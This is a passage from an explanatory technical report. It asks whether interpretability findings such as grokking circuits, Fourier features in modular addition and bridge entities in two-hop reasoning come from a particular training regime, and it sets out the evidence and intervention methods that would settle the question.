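# Testing whether an interpretability finding is specific to a training regime or a generic effect of longer training

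## The question, and the tools needed to ask it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. A training algorithm produces these computations by adjusting the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the training data. Researchers look for the mechanism, the internal computation that causes a behaviour, and for the circuit that carries it out in a given network. A circuit is a set of neurons, layers or attention heads (units that move information from one position in the input to another). Researchers also claim, for some findings, that the network has the mechanism because of its training regime. The regime is everything that determines how training goes: data, objective, optimiser, regularisation, initial weights and duration.

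Suppose a research group trains a small language model with a new objective, and the model solves test problems that were not in its training data. The group finds four attention heads that seem responsible for this. When it sets their outputs to zero, test accuracy falls from 98% to chance. The group then publishes the four heads as a circuit and attributes the circuit to the new objective.

The zeroing experiment supports only part of this. It compares one network with and without the four heads, so it is good evidence that the heads matter in that network. A claim about the objective needs a comparison in which the training changes, and the group never made one. If it had trained the same model with the usual objective for long enough, it might have found the same heads, or other heads doing the same job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of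 the field, notes that an explanation of one trained model does not by itself establish that the mechanism works the same way at other stages of training, or in other models of the same kind.

### Three explanations for one circuit

The new regime may have created the mechanism, in which case a network trained under the standard regime would lack it at every comparable stage, however long the run. Some methods are designed to create mechanisms. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), for example, describes a way to train a network until its internals implement a causal model chosen in advance.

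 Even with such a method, only a standard run can tell whether the structure needed inducing.

Or the regime may have changed only when the mechanism forms. The standard run would build the same mechanism earlier or later, so comparing the two runs at the same step would make a difference in progress look like a difference in mechanism.

The remaining possibility is that every successful run has the mechanism, because the task more or less demands it. A comparison in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily this possibility can be left open. The researchers trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. One model started from BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network, and started from random weights.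 Both fitted the training data almost perfectly (above 99%), but on test data BERT scored 88% and the LSTM 46%. The researchers found part of the logical structure of the task inside BERT and none of it inside the LSTM. This contrast helps answer their question, which was what drove BERT's success. But it would be weak evidence that BERT's pretraining produced the structure, because any network that solved the task might contain it, and the LSTM did not solve the task.

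All successful networks can share a mechanism even if it appears sooner under one training regime, so a difference in timing is not evidence against a common solution. Showing either that the solution is common or that the regime only changes the timing is enough to refute the claim that the regime created the mechanism.

### Grokking

The timing explanation matters because networks can keep changing after they have fitted their training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

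Their best-known example is division modulo 97, arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96 that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The full table has about 9,300 entries. The researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on half of them and held back the rest for validation. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about numerical order or size. Training accuracy reached almost 100% before step 1,000. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss, which also measures how confident the wrong answers are, rose for most of that time before falling. Anyone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

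The delay depends on the amount of data. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all. With more data, the training and validation curves rose more nearly together, a pattern called steady learning in this report. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of the table increased the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Dataset size is part of the regime, and in this range it changed the time to generalisation by a large factor while final accuracy stayed at 100%. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

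### Why a fitted network keeps changing

Part of the answer is weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero during training. In the version that Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, each step updates a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay, and g the optimiser's correction for errors on the training data. Their usual settings were η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step shrinks a weight by 0.1% unless g offsets this. A weight that doesn't help lower the training loss keeps about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. Once the network fits its data, g becomes small, but the decay continues. It therefore keeps favouring solutions that fit the data with smaller weights over one that memorises the data with many large weights.

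Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, built a task where this process is visible. The input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s, and the network must answer whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other twenty-seven digits are irrelevant. The network trains on a fixed set of 1,200 strings and first memorises them, using large weights on all thirty inputs. Weight decay then shrinks the weights on the irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumps when the last of these weights disappear. Most of the weights move smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, so the sudden jump in accuracy comes from a gradual change.

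Pearce and colleagues then trained more than a thousand networks on this task under different settings. With too little weight decay, the network only memorised the training data. More decay produced the delayed jump, and still more made training and test loss fall together. With even more, the network learned nothing. Grokking and steady learning can thus result from different amounts of weight decay, which is a good reason not to assume that they produce different mechanisms.

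Weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because the million-step run on division used none. Without it, the weights still change after every training answer is correct, because the usual training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. Above a certain size, networks can fit the training data and still do badly on test data, and their weights take a long time to leave that range. *Omnigrok* also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the set-up somewhat non-standard. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

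Networks can also keep changing after the test curve has flattened. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked the effective rank of the table of vectors that represents the input numbers, which is roughly the number of independent directions the table uses. In simple networks trained on modular arithmetic, the rank at the moment of generalisation was three to five times its final value, which it reached at least 10,000 steps later. Two runs with slightly different limits on weight size had ranks of about 46 and 48 at that moment. With further training, one stayed near 42 and the other fell to about 12. The run that stayed high had only partly generalised, so this is not a clean comparison of two successful networks. It does show that a single early measurement can miss a difference that emerges later, as well as suggest one that does not last.

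### Looking inside: two interventions and one observation

Ablation means removing a component, or overwriting its output with something uninformative, to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A researcher replaces one layer's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". If it doesn't, the layer was necessary, but its role is still unclear. The layer might help the model process English, state facts or recognise landmarks, and damage to any of these abilities could spoil the answer.

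An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is more selective. It replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs for a given input) with its activation on a different input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save one layer's output, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" means that the layer carries information about the landmark or its city.

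These two interventions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer, ablating one changes little because the other still supplies it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active only when a researcher disables the usual ones; in one study the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves an extreme version for an idealised model, where patching any single component flips the decision and ablating any single component does not. If one training regime produces more redundancy than another, single-component ablations could make a mechanism look absent from a network that has two copies of it.

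A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state at earlier layers, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and ranking first at the last layer.

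Ablation and interchange interventions can support causal claims because they change the computation and reveal the effect. The logit lens reads information from a layer without changing the computation, so it can't show whether later layers use that information. It also relies on early layers storing information in the format used at the last layer, which they often don't. Lens readings could therefore differ between two training regimes simply because their networks store the same intermediate result in different formats.

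### The algorithm and the circuit

Saying that two networks have "the same mechanism" can mean that they run the same algorithm or that they use the same circuit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum describes an algorithm, without reference to neurons. A claim about where in the network the intermediate sum is represented concerns the circuit.

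An interchange intervention tests both at once. We run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activation at the suspected location, and insert it while the network adds (1, 2, 3). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. One swap is not enough, because a location that held the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. Replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 5, 9) separates the hypotheses, since the first still predicts 12 but the second predicts 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs.

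Suppose a researcher trains a second network under another regime. It may pass the same test at a different location, or only when the researcher swaps several locations together. In either case, the two regimes produce the same algorithm but different circuits. The second network may instead add the last two numbers first, so that its algorithm differs even though every output is the same. The researcher cannot distinguish these cases by measuring accuracy or listing the important components.

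Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components that carry an algorithm change during a single training run while the algorithm persists. Separate runs of the same recipe can also differ. For example, networks that learn modular addition with a Fourier circuit, the subject of the next section, settle on different frequencies from run to run. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the regimes taught different algorithms, and a researcher who calls a mechanism regime-specific has to say whether the claim is about the algorithm or the circuit.

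## Modular addition learned with and without a delay

Addition modulo a prime is one of the few tasks for which researchers can write down the algorithm that a trained network uses, so it is a good task for testing whether a network that groks learns a different mechanism from one that learns steadily. In the closest comparison so far, both kinds of network had the same kind of internal features, but some networks stored them much more compactly than others. These differences seem to come from the training settings, including the one used to control the delay, rather than from the delay itself.

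### Adding with sines and cosines

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hour hand goes around a circle. A network can add modulo 113 the same way by treating each number as a position on a circle. It represents the number a by the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then adds two numbers by adding their angles. Since 113·w is a whole number of turns, sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically.

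The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and the calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding table, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes a score, which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise:
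   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once, adds the scores, and picks the c with the highest total.

Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113, and let k = 14. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is twelve times 113 with 44 left over, the number 100 sits 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2°. The number 50 sits at 70.1°. Step 2 gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, the cosine of 210.3°. The number 37 also sits at 210.3°, so it scores 1. But 45 sits at 207.1° and scores 0.998, which is almost as good. The network needs other frequencies to tell the two apart:

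| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

Frequency 35 eliminates 45 but leaves 53 with a score close to the top one. Frequency 52 then lowers the score of 53. A trained network also weights some frequencies more than others, which this example leaves out.

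### Evidence that networks use this algorithm

The three frequencies in the table come from a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data and a weight decay of 1. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and generalised around epoch 10,000.

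To find out what the network had learned, they used the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A table with no periodic structure would contain a little of all 56 possible frequencies. The network's embedding table contained noticeable amounts of only six, and later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in steps 3 and 4, accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

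Nanda and colleagues then tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the values from the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. They also found that the output layer uses ten directions in the middle layer, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Four more networks with different seeds passed similar tests, each using its own three or four frequencies.

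This is better evidence than zeroing a component and watching accuracy fall, because a wrong formula would probably not have produced values that worked as replacements.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy is still flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the network's output. It falls as the Fourier circuit improves, even if memorised answers still outweigh the circuit's contribution in the full network. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

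Until epoch 1,400 the network memorised its data, and neither excluded loss nor restricted loss showed any sign of the circuit. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was relying more and more on the Fourier circuit for the training examples long before the circuit helped on the test examples. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped.

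Two checkpoints with equally poor test accuracy can therefore contain very different amounts of the circuit, so test accuracy is an unreliable way to decide whether runs from different regimes are at the same stage. Restricted and excluded loss would be better guides, but both depend on the key frequencies, which the researchers read from the finished network.

These results compare early and late checkpoints of one run. They show that a network that groks builds a Fourier circuit, and roughly when, but not whether a network that learns steadily would build something else. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking vs. Learning* that earlier work on grokking had the same limitation, because it compared the network that generalises with the memorising network it used to be.

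Nanda and colleagues reported some evidence across regimes in an appendix. When they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the transformer generalised immediately and still used the Fourier algorithm. With 70% of the pairs, it used three frequencies, and the sum of cosines accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores. With 80%, the fit was much looser, at 64% of the variation. These runs make it unlikely that the Fourier circuit requires a long delay, but they differ from the grokking runs in data as well as timing.

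The same appendix shows that the type of regularisation also affects how a network stores the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The networks still grokked at moderate dropout rates, but their embedding tables no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. At the lowest rate, the sum of cosines accounted for only 71–74% of the variation in the scores. Nanda and colleagues suspected that these networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of what it computes.

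### Switching the delay on and off

To separate the delay from the data, researchers need a way to control the delay while the data stay fixed. *Omnigrok* provides one: multiply all the initial weights by a constant. Suppose the weights start at a size w_start, above the critical size w_c at which networks generalise, and a decay of strength γ is the only thing that shrinks them. Their size at time t is then roughly w_start·e^(−γt). They reach the critical size after

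t ≈ ln(w_start / w_c) / γ

A network that starts at twice the critical size has a delay of about 0.69/γ, and starting at four times the critical size doubles that delay. A network that starts below the critical size has no delay.

*Omnigrok* tested this on a small artificial task in which one network learns to imitate another. Networks whose initial weights were half the standard size generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. Networks whose initial weights were twice the standard size failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. Starting a transformer with smaller weights and holding their overall size constant made its training and test accuracy rise almost together as it learned addition modulo 113.

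Researchers disagree about whether the size of the weights causes the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all generalised at a similar weight size, which fits the idea of a critical value. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay while their weights were growing. Grokked and steadily trained networks can still be compared without settling this, as long as the multiplier reliably turns the delay on and off.

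A bigger concern is that the multiplier may change more than the timing. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes "lazy" training, in which a network behaves almost like a linear model and fits the data without learning new features, from "rich" training, in which its features change. In its experiments, the initial scale affected both the delay and the final test loss, mainly by changing how rich the training was. So if two networks with different initial scales differ, the cause could be the scale rather than the delay. A similarity between them is easier to interpret, because it holds even though both the scale and the delay changed.

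### Comparing grokked and steadily trained networks

Manning-Coe and colleagues used the multiplier, which they call w₀, to produce both kinds of network. Within each task they kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. They defined the grokking time as

t_grok = t_test − t_train

where t_train is the epoch at which a network comes within 5% of its maximum training accuracy, and t_test is the corresponding epoch for test accuracy. A run counts as grokking if t_grok is greater than t_train. If a network fits its training data at epoch 20 and generalises at epoch 30, it counts as a steady learner. If it generalises at epoch 50, it has grokked.

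For modular addition, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. Grokking began at a multiplier of about 0.4. The delay was modest, with a plateau from roughly epoch 20 to epoch 47, so the network took a little over twice as long to generalise as to fit its training data. For the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the ratio was about seven. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about networks that generalise after a very long delay.

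Their other task comes from physics. The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet, in this case a 16 × 16 grid of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1). At low temperature neighbouring spins tend to align, and at high temperature they point in random directions. The network, a small convolutional network of the type used for images, saw 300 snapshots of such grids and had to classify each as ordered or disordered. Two quantities can help:

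energy: E = −Σ s_i·s_j, summed over neighbouring pairs
magnetisation: M = Σ s_i, summed over all spins

Energy is low when neighbours agree, and magnetisation is far from zero when most spins point the same way. Either quantity is usually enough, but magnetisation fails when the left half of the grid points up and the right half points down. It is then zero, as it would be on average for random spins. The energy is −448, close to the minimum of −512, because only 32 of the 512 neighbouring pairs disagree (the grid wraps around at its edges). Manning-Coe and colleagues included snapshots of this kind so that a network using energy would do better. On this task grokking began at a multiplier of about 3.

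The number of runs is uncertain because the main text reports averages over five seeds for the Ising task and ten for modular addition, while the captions in an appendix reverse these numbers.

### The same features, with some exceptions

In the Ising networks, Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's input signal correlated with energy and with magnetisation. The main text reports that every final-layer neuron correlated almost perfectly with energy, positively or negatively, in both regimes. According to the appendix, however, the final layer of three grokked networks (out of ten or five, depending on which seed count is right) deviated significantly from energy and correlated with magnetisation instead. One seed also persistently failed to grok, and it may be among the three. Energy was still the dominant feature across the grokked networks, but the two regimes were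 less alike than the main text suggests.

For modular addition, they measured how far each neuron specialises in one frequency. The measure is the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics and which *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already applied to this task. For neuron k, take the Fourier transform of its weights, and call the size of component ν W̃_νk. Then

IPR(k) = Σ_ν |W̃_νk|⁴ / (Σ_ν |W̃_νk|²)²

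A neuron's IPR is 1 if its weights contain a single component and 1/n if they are spread evenly over n components. A neuron that uses the cosine and sine of one frequency equally therefore scores 0.5, and one that uses 113 components equally scores about 0.009. The average IPR was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones. Both values suggest that most neurons use a single frequency, and Manning-Coe and colleagues concluded that the two regimes produce the same features.

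Two papers support using the IPR as a sign of the Fourier solution. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that the IPRs of individual neurons shift to high values when a network groks modular addition. *Grokking modular arithmetic* gives a set of periodic weights that solves the task exactly in a simple network, and training finds approximately these weights. However, a high IPR doesn't guarantee that a network generalises, because Fourier signals can also appear in networks that never generalise, as a later case shows.

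The two tasks differed in whether progress was visible during the plateau. In modular addition, the IPR rose while test accuracy was flat, which agrees with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues saw. In the Ising task, the correlation with energy stayed roughly constant until the network generalised. During the plateau, the training steps pointed almost directly towards zero weights, as they would if weight decay were causing nearly all of the change in the weights.

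### Where the difference in compression comes from

Two networks can have the same features and still need different numbers of weights to store them. To measure this, Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and recorded test accuracy. They repeated this for every fraction p of removed weights and calculated the area a under the accuracy curve:

a = ∫ a(p) dp, compressibility c = 1 / (1 − a)

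Suppose accuracy stays at 100% until 80% of the weights are removed and then drops to zero. The area is 0.8 and the compressibility is 5. If accuracy instead holds until 95% are removed, the compressibility is 20.

For modular addition, steadily trained networks became more compressible as the multiplier decreased below 0.4. Their training loss rose roughly linearly with compressibility, a trade-off that Manning-Coe and colleagues call the compressive regime. The multiplier did not significantly affect the compressibility of grokked networks. This looks like a difference between grokking and steady learning, and Manning-Coe and colleagues present it as one in their abstract, where they report that steady training can compress a network 25-fold, five times as much as grokking.

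The 25-fold result, however, doesn't come from a matched comparison. Those networks used a weight decay of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the value in the main experiments, and the fivefold advantage is relative to the main experiments. Weight decay strongly affects the delay. *Omnigrok* found that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay, and Manning-Coe reports in a 2025 conference abstract that grokking time appears to follow a power law in weight decay over more than four orders of magnitude. The comparison therefore changes two settings that each affect both the delay and the weights.

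An appendix compares two multipliers at the higher weight decay, which is a fairer comparison. To keep 95% accuracy, networks with a multiplier of 2 needed about 32% of their weights, while networks with a multiplier of 1 needed only 5%. Initial scale therefore had a large effect. The result would also show an effect of grokking if only the networks with the larger multiplier grokked, but it is unclear whether that happened. Both multipliers would have been well inside the grokking range at the lower weight decay, so if either produced steady learning at the higher one, the boundary of that range must have moved.

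The most compressed networks also cast doubt on the idea of "same features, different encodings", because they don't just encode the usual Fourier features more compactly. Their average IPR fell by almost a factor of ten, and Manning-Coe and colleagues describe the Fourier representation as breaking down. They also found a milder loss of specialisation throughout the compressive regime, which is hard to reconcile with the higher average IPR they report for steady learning in the main text. The most compressed networks were also close to the point where learning fails, since networks with 30% more weight decay didn't learn.

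Steady learning does not always produce the compressive regime either. The regime disappeared when the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each update) increased from 64 to 200, and the two regimes then no longer differed significantly in IPR. The Ising networks showed no clear relationship between the weight multiplier and compressibility. When Manning-Coe and colleagues removed weights according to their influence on the output instead of their size, grokking brought no consistent advantage or disadvantage. In that analysis they attribute compressibility to the weight multiplier and not to grokking, which seems the right reading of all the results. Other parts of the training regime can have similar effects. In a later case, changing the learning rule alters the size of a circuit but not its algorithm.

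It also matters when compressibility is measured, as it did for effective rank in Truong's networks. In every modular addition run, compressibility peaked soon after the network generalised and then fell. The peak was 50% above the final value in steady learning and 67% above it in grokking.

### Whether the algorithm is the same

Networks with matching features may still use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks similar in structure to Nanda and colleagues' network often solve modular addition in a qualitatively different way. It calls the algorithm described above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

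*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for identifying a number from its remainders after division by several others. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer fits all the groups, much as in the table of scores above. Anyone who claims that grokking and steady learning produce the same algorithm therefore needs to specify whether they mean the abstract algorithm or the detailed version of it, and an average IPR can't settle whether the detailed versions are the same.

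It is also weak evidence about whether the circuits match, because it doesn't depend on which frequencies a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on their sizes and phases at the start of training. Multiplying every initial weight by the same number doesn't change which frequency starts out largest. Comparing grokked and steadily trained networks that share a seed would therefore be informative. If they ended up with the same frequencies, the similarity would extend beyond the type of feature to the particular circuit.

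Manning-Coe and colleagues based their conclusion about features on correlations and Fourier analysis. They removed weights to measure compression but did not use interchange interventions to test what the features do. This leaves some ambiguity in the Ising task, because energy and magnetisation are related. In the steadily trained networks, the final-layer neurons correlated at around 0.99 with energy and 0.9 with the absolute value of magnetisation. A researcher could separate the two by finding snapshots with the same energy but different magnetisation, then swapping a neuron's activation between them. If the neuron represents only energy, the classification should not change.

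For modular addition, the researcher would have to swap the activations for one frequency at a time, because replacing the whole hidden layer would replace the answer. Suppose the network is adding 100 and 50, and the researcher gives the neurons for frequency 35 the activations they have for a pair that sums to 60. If these neurons represent the sum, their contribution to the scores should now peak at 60, while the contributions of the other frequencies still peak at 37. Any pair that sums to 60 should have the same effect. The algorithm predicts the new score of every candidate answer, so the researcher could check whether the predictions hold equally well in grokked and steadily trained networks.

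## Two-step factual reasoning with sparse and full supervision

To answer "In what year was Barack's wife born?" without writing out any steps, a network has to combine two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Small transformers can learn to combine facts this way after very long training, or much sooner if their training data contain more two-step questions. In the one direct comparison, networks trained in these two ways seem to use the same mechanism. However, researchers have shown only that they can read the bridge entity inside both networks, not that both networks use it.

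### An artificial world of 40,000 facts

The standard version of the task comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024). They generated random facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of these links it to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Entities and relations are arbitrary symbols, so a network can't guess a fact from a name.

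The network trains on all 40,000 facts individually and on some two-step questions. These training questions use only 38,000 of the facts (the ordinary facts). The other 2,000 (the held-out facts) appear in training only individually. Wang and colleagues then test the network on new questions that combine two ordinary facts and on questions that combine two held-out facts.

Each fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, so this world contains 800,000 two-step questions, about 722,000 of which use only ordinary facts. Researchers choose the ratio φ, the number of two-step training questions per ordinary fact. At φ = 7.2 the network trains on 273,600 questions, or 38% of the 722,000, and at φ = 18 it trains on 684,000, or 95%.

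### A circuit that forms during the delay

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer at φ = 7.2, and it had fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Its accuracy on new questions about ordinary facts never exceeded 9.2% up to that point, and came close to 100% only after about fifty times as many steps. Its accuracy on questions about held-out facts did not improve in 2 million steps.

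To find out what changed during the delay, they examined 300 training questions in a network trained at φ = 9. The logit lens, which reads a layer's state as if it were the final output, showed the bridge entity at layer 5, at the position of the first relation ("wife" in the example). They used interchange interventions to test whether the answer depended on this state. They replaced it with the state from a question that had a different answer and differed in one symbol, such as "boss" instead of "wife".

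The causal strength of that state is the fraction of questions whose answer changes. At layer 5, it was very low when the network had just fitted its training data and grew substantially during the delay. Wang and colleagues concluded that the early network mostly memorised an answer for each complete question. The later network looks up Barack's wife in its lower layers, holds Michelle at layer 5, and looks up her birth year in its upper layers. They call this the generalising circuit.

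The lens alone would not have revealed the change, because the bridge entity was readable at layer 5 throughout. The causal test counts any change of answer, so it shows that the state affects the answer but not that the state represents Michelle.

Wang and colleagues explain the transition by how much each solution has to store. At φ = 7.2, memorising everything requires storing 40,000 facts plus 273,600 answers. The circuit needs at most two copies of the facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and that solution's advantage grows with φ. As expected from this explanation, both a higher φ and stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

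The same account explains the failure on held-out facts. No training question uses them in the second step, so nothing in training leads the network to store them in its upper layers. Two experiments support this. When the task was to compare two people's ages, the network looked up both facts in its lower layers and generalised to held-out facts. When Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that both halves shared one store of facts, the network slowly learned to combine held-out facts as well.

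They also claim that transformers learn this skill only through grokking, but one of their own runs is a counterexample. At φ = 18, the network learned steadily, reaching 96.7% on new questions about ordinary facts before it had finished fitting its training data. They did their circuit analysis at φ = 9, so it remained open whether the network trained at φ = 18 had the same circuit.

### Three training sets for one architecture

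*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared slow and fast learning more directly. He, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of world, held out 2,000 of the 40,000 facts, and used a transformer that shares weights across layers. They set φ to 18, where Wang and colleagues had seen almost no delay for ordinary facts, so the delay of interest is the one for held-out facts.

They trained the network on three sets of questions:

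| First fact | Second fact | Sparse supervision | Full supervision | Second step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | In training | In training | In training |
| Held-out | Ordinary | Absent | In training | Absent |
| Ordinary | Held-out | Absent | In training | In training |
| Held-out | Held-out | Test only | Test only | Test only |

Each extra question contains exactly one held-out fact, so the test questions stay out of training in all three conditions.

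With sparse supervision, the network fitted its training data at about 0.1 million steps. Over the next 0.2 million steps, the bridge entity became readable in its middle layers for the test questions. The network then gradually learned to use that entity to answer the questions, and performance stabilised after 1 million steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found a similar delay in a network that applies the same four layers repeatedly. At φ = 7.2, it fitted its training data after roughly 100 epochs and learned to combine held-out facts thousands of epochs later. An eight-layer transformer without shared weights never learned to combine them.

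In the network trained with full supervision, He and colleagues found that within 0.3 million steps every correct answer to a test question came with a readable bridge entity. They concluded that the two networks are functionally equivalent. In their view, the reasoning path forms early for ordinary facts, and the long delay is the time the network takes to extend that path to rarely practised facts.

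The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a peer-reviewed venue, in July 2026, and its published abstract keeps the preprint's three main claims. He and colleagues now ask whether a grokked model is "truly superior", where the preprint asked whether it is superior on downstream tasks. They also describe the reasoning path as both easy to acquire and naturally established. These changes slightly broaden the framing, but in the abstract they mention no new test of whether the networks use the path.

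### A grokking curve without a readable bridge

In the third condition, the network gets extra practice with held-out facts in the second step only. Its accuracy on the test questions rises long after it has fitted its training data, so the curve looks like grokking. But He and colleagues looked at the middle layers and found that the network was not reaching the correct answers by first recovering the correct bridge entity, a pattern they call "fake grokking".

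If this is right, a modest change in the data produced a similar accuracy curve through a different mechanism. But it is hard to see how the network could answer without the bridge at all. In this condition, the training data connect "Barack" and "wife" to other facts only through Michelle. A network that ignored her could still use the second relation to narrow down the answer, but each relation has about ten held-out facts, so guessing among them would succeed about one time in ten. A network with high accuracy must therefore have information that identifies Michelle, or at least separates her from most other entities. This information may be in a format that the lens can't read, or in a different place.

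Some evidence supports the first possibility. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer in a way meant to make it keep the bridge entity in readable form. The network started to do so but soon stopped.

Accurate answers can also come from a real shortcut, which interventions can expose. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to 40 facts, and the networks did well even on chains of 80. When the researchers replaced internal states one at a time on a 60-step question, only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect. The networks were inferring the answer from the last few relations without following the chain. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that the last few relations no longer revealed the answer. They report no comparable intervention on their third network.

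### What happens when the networks learn new facts

Further training gives more convincing evidence that the third network is different. He and colleagues trained each network on 2,000 new facts about existing entities. To keep the networks from forgetting what they knew, the researchers also included 8,000 of the ordinary facts and all the two-step questions those facts can answer. None of these questions used a new fact.

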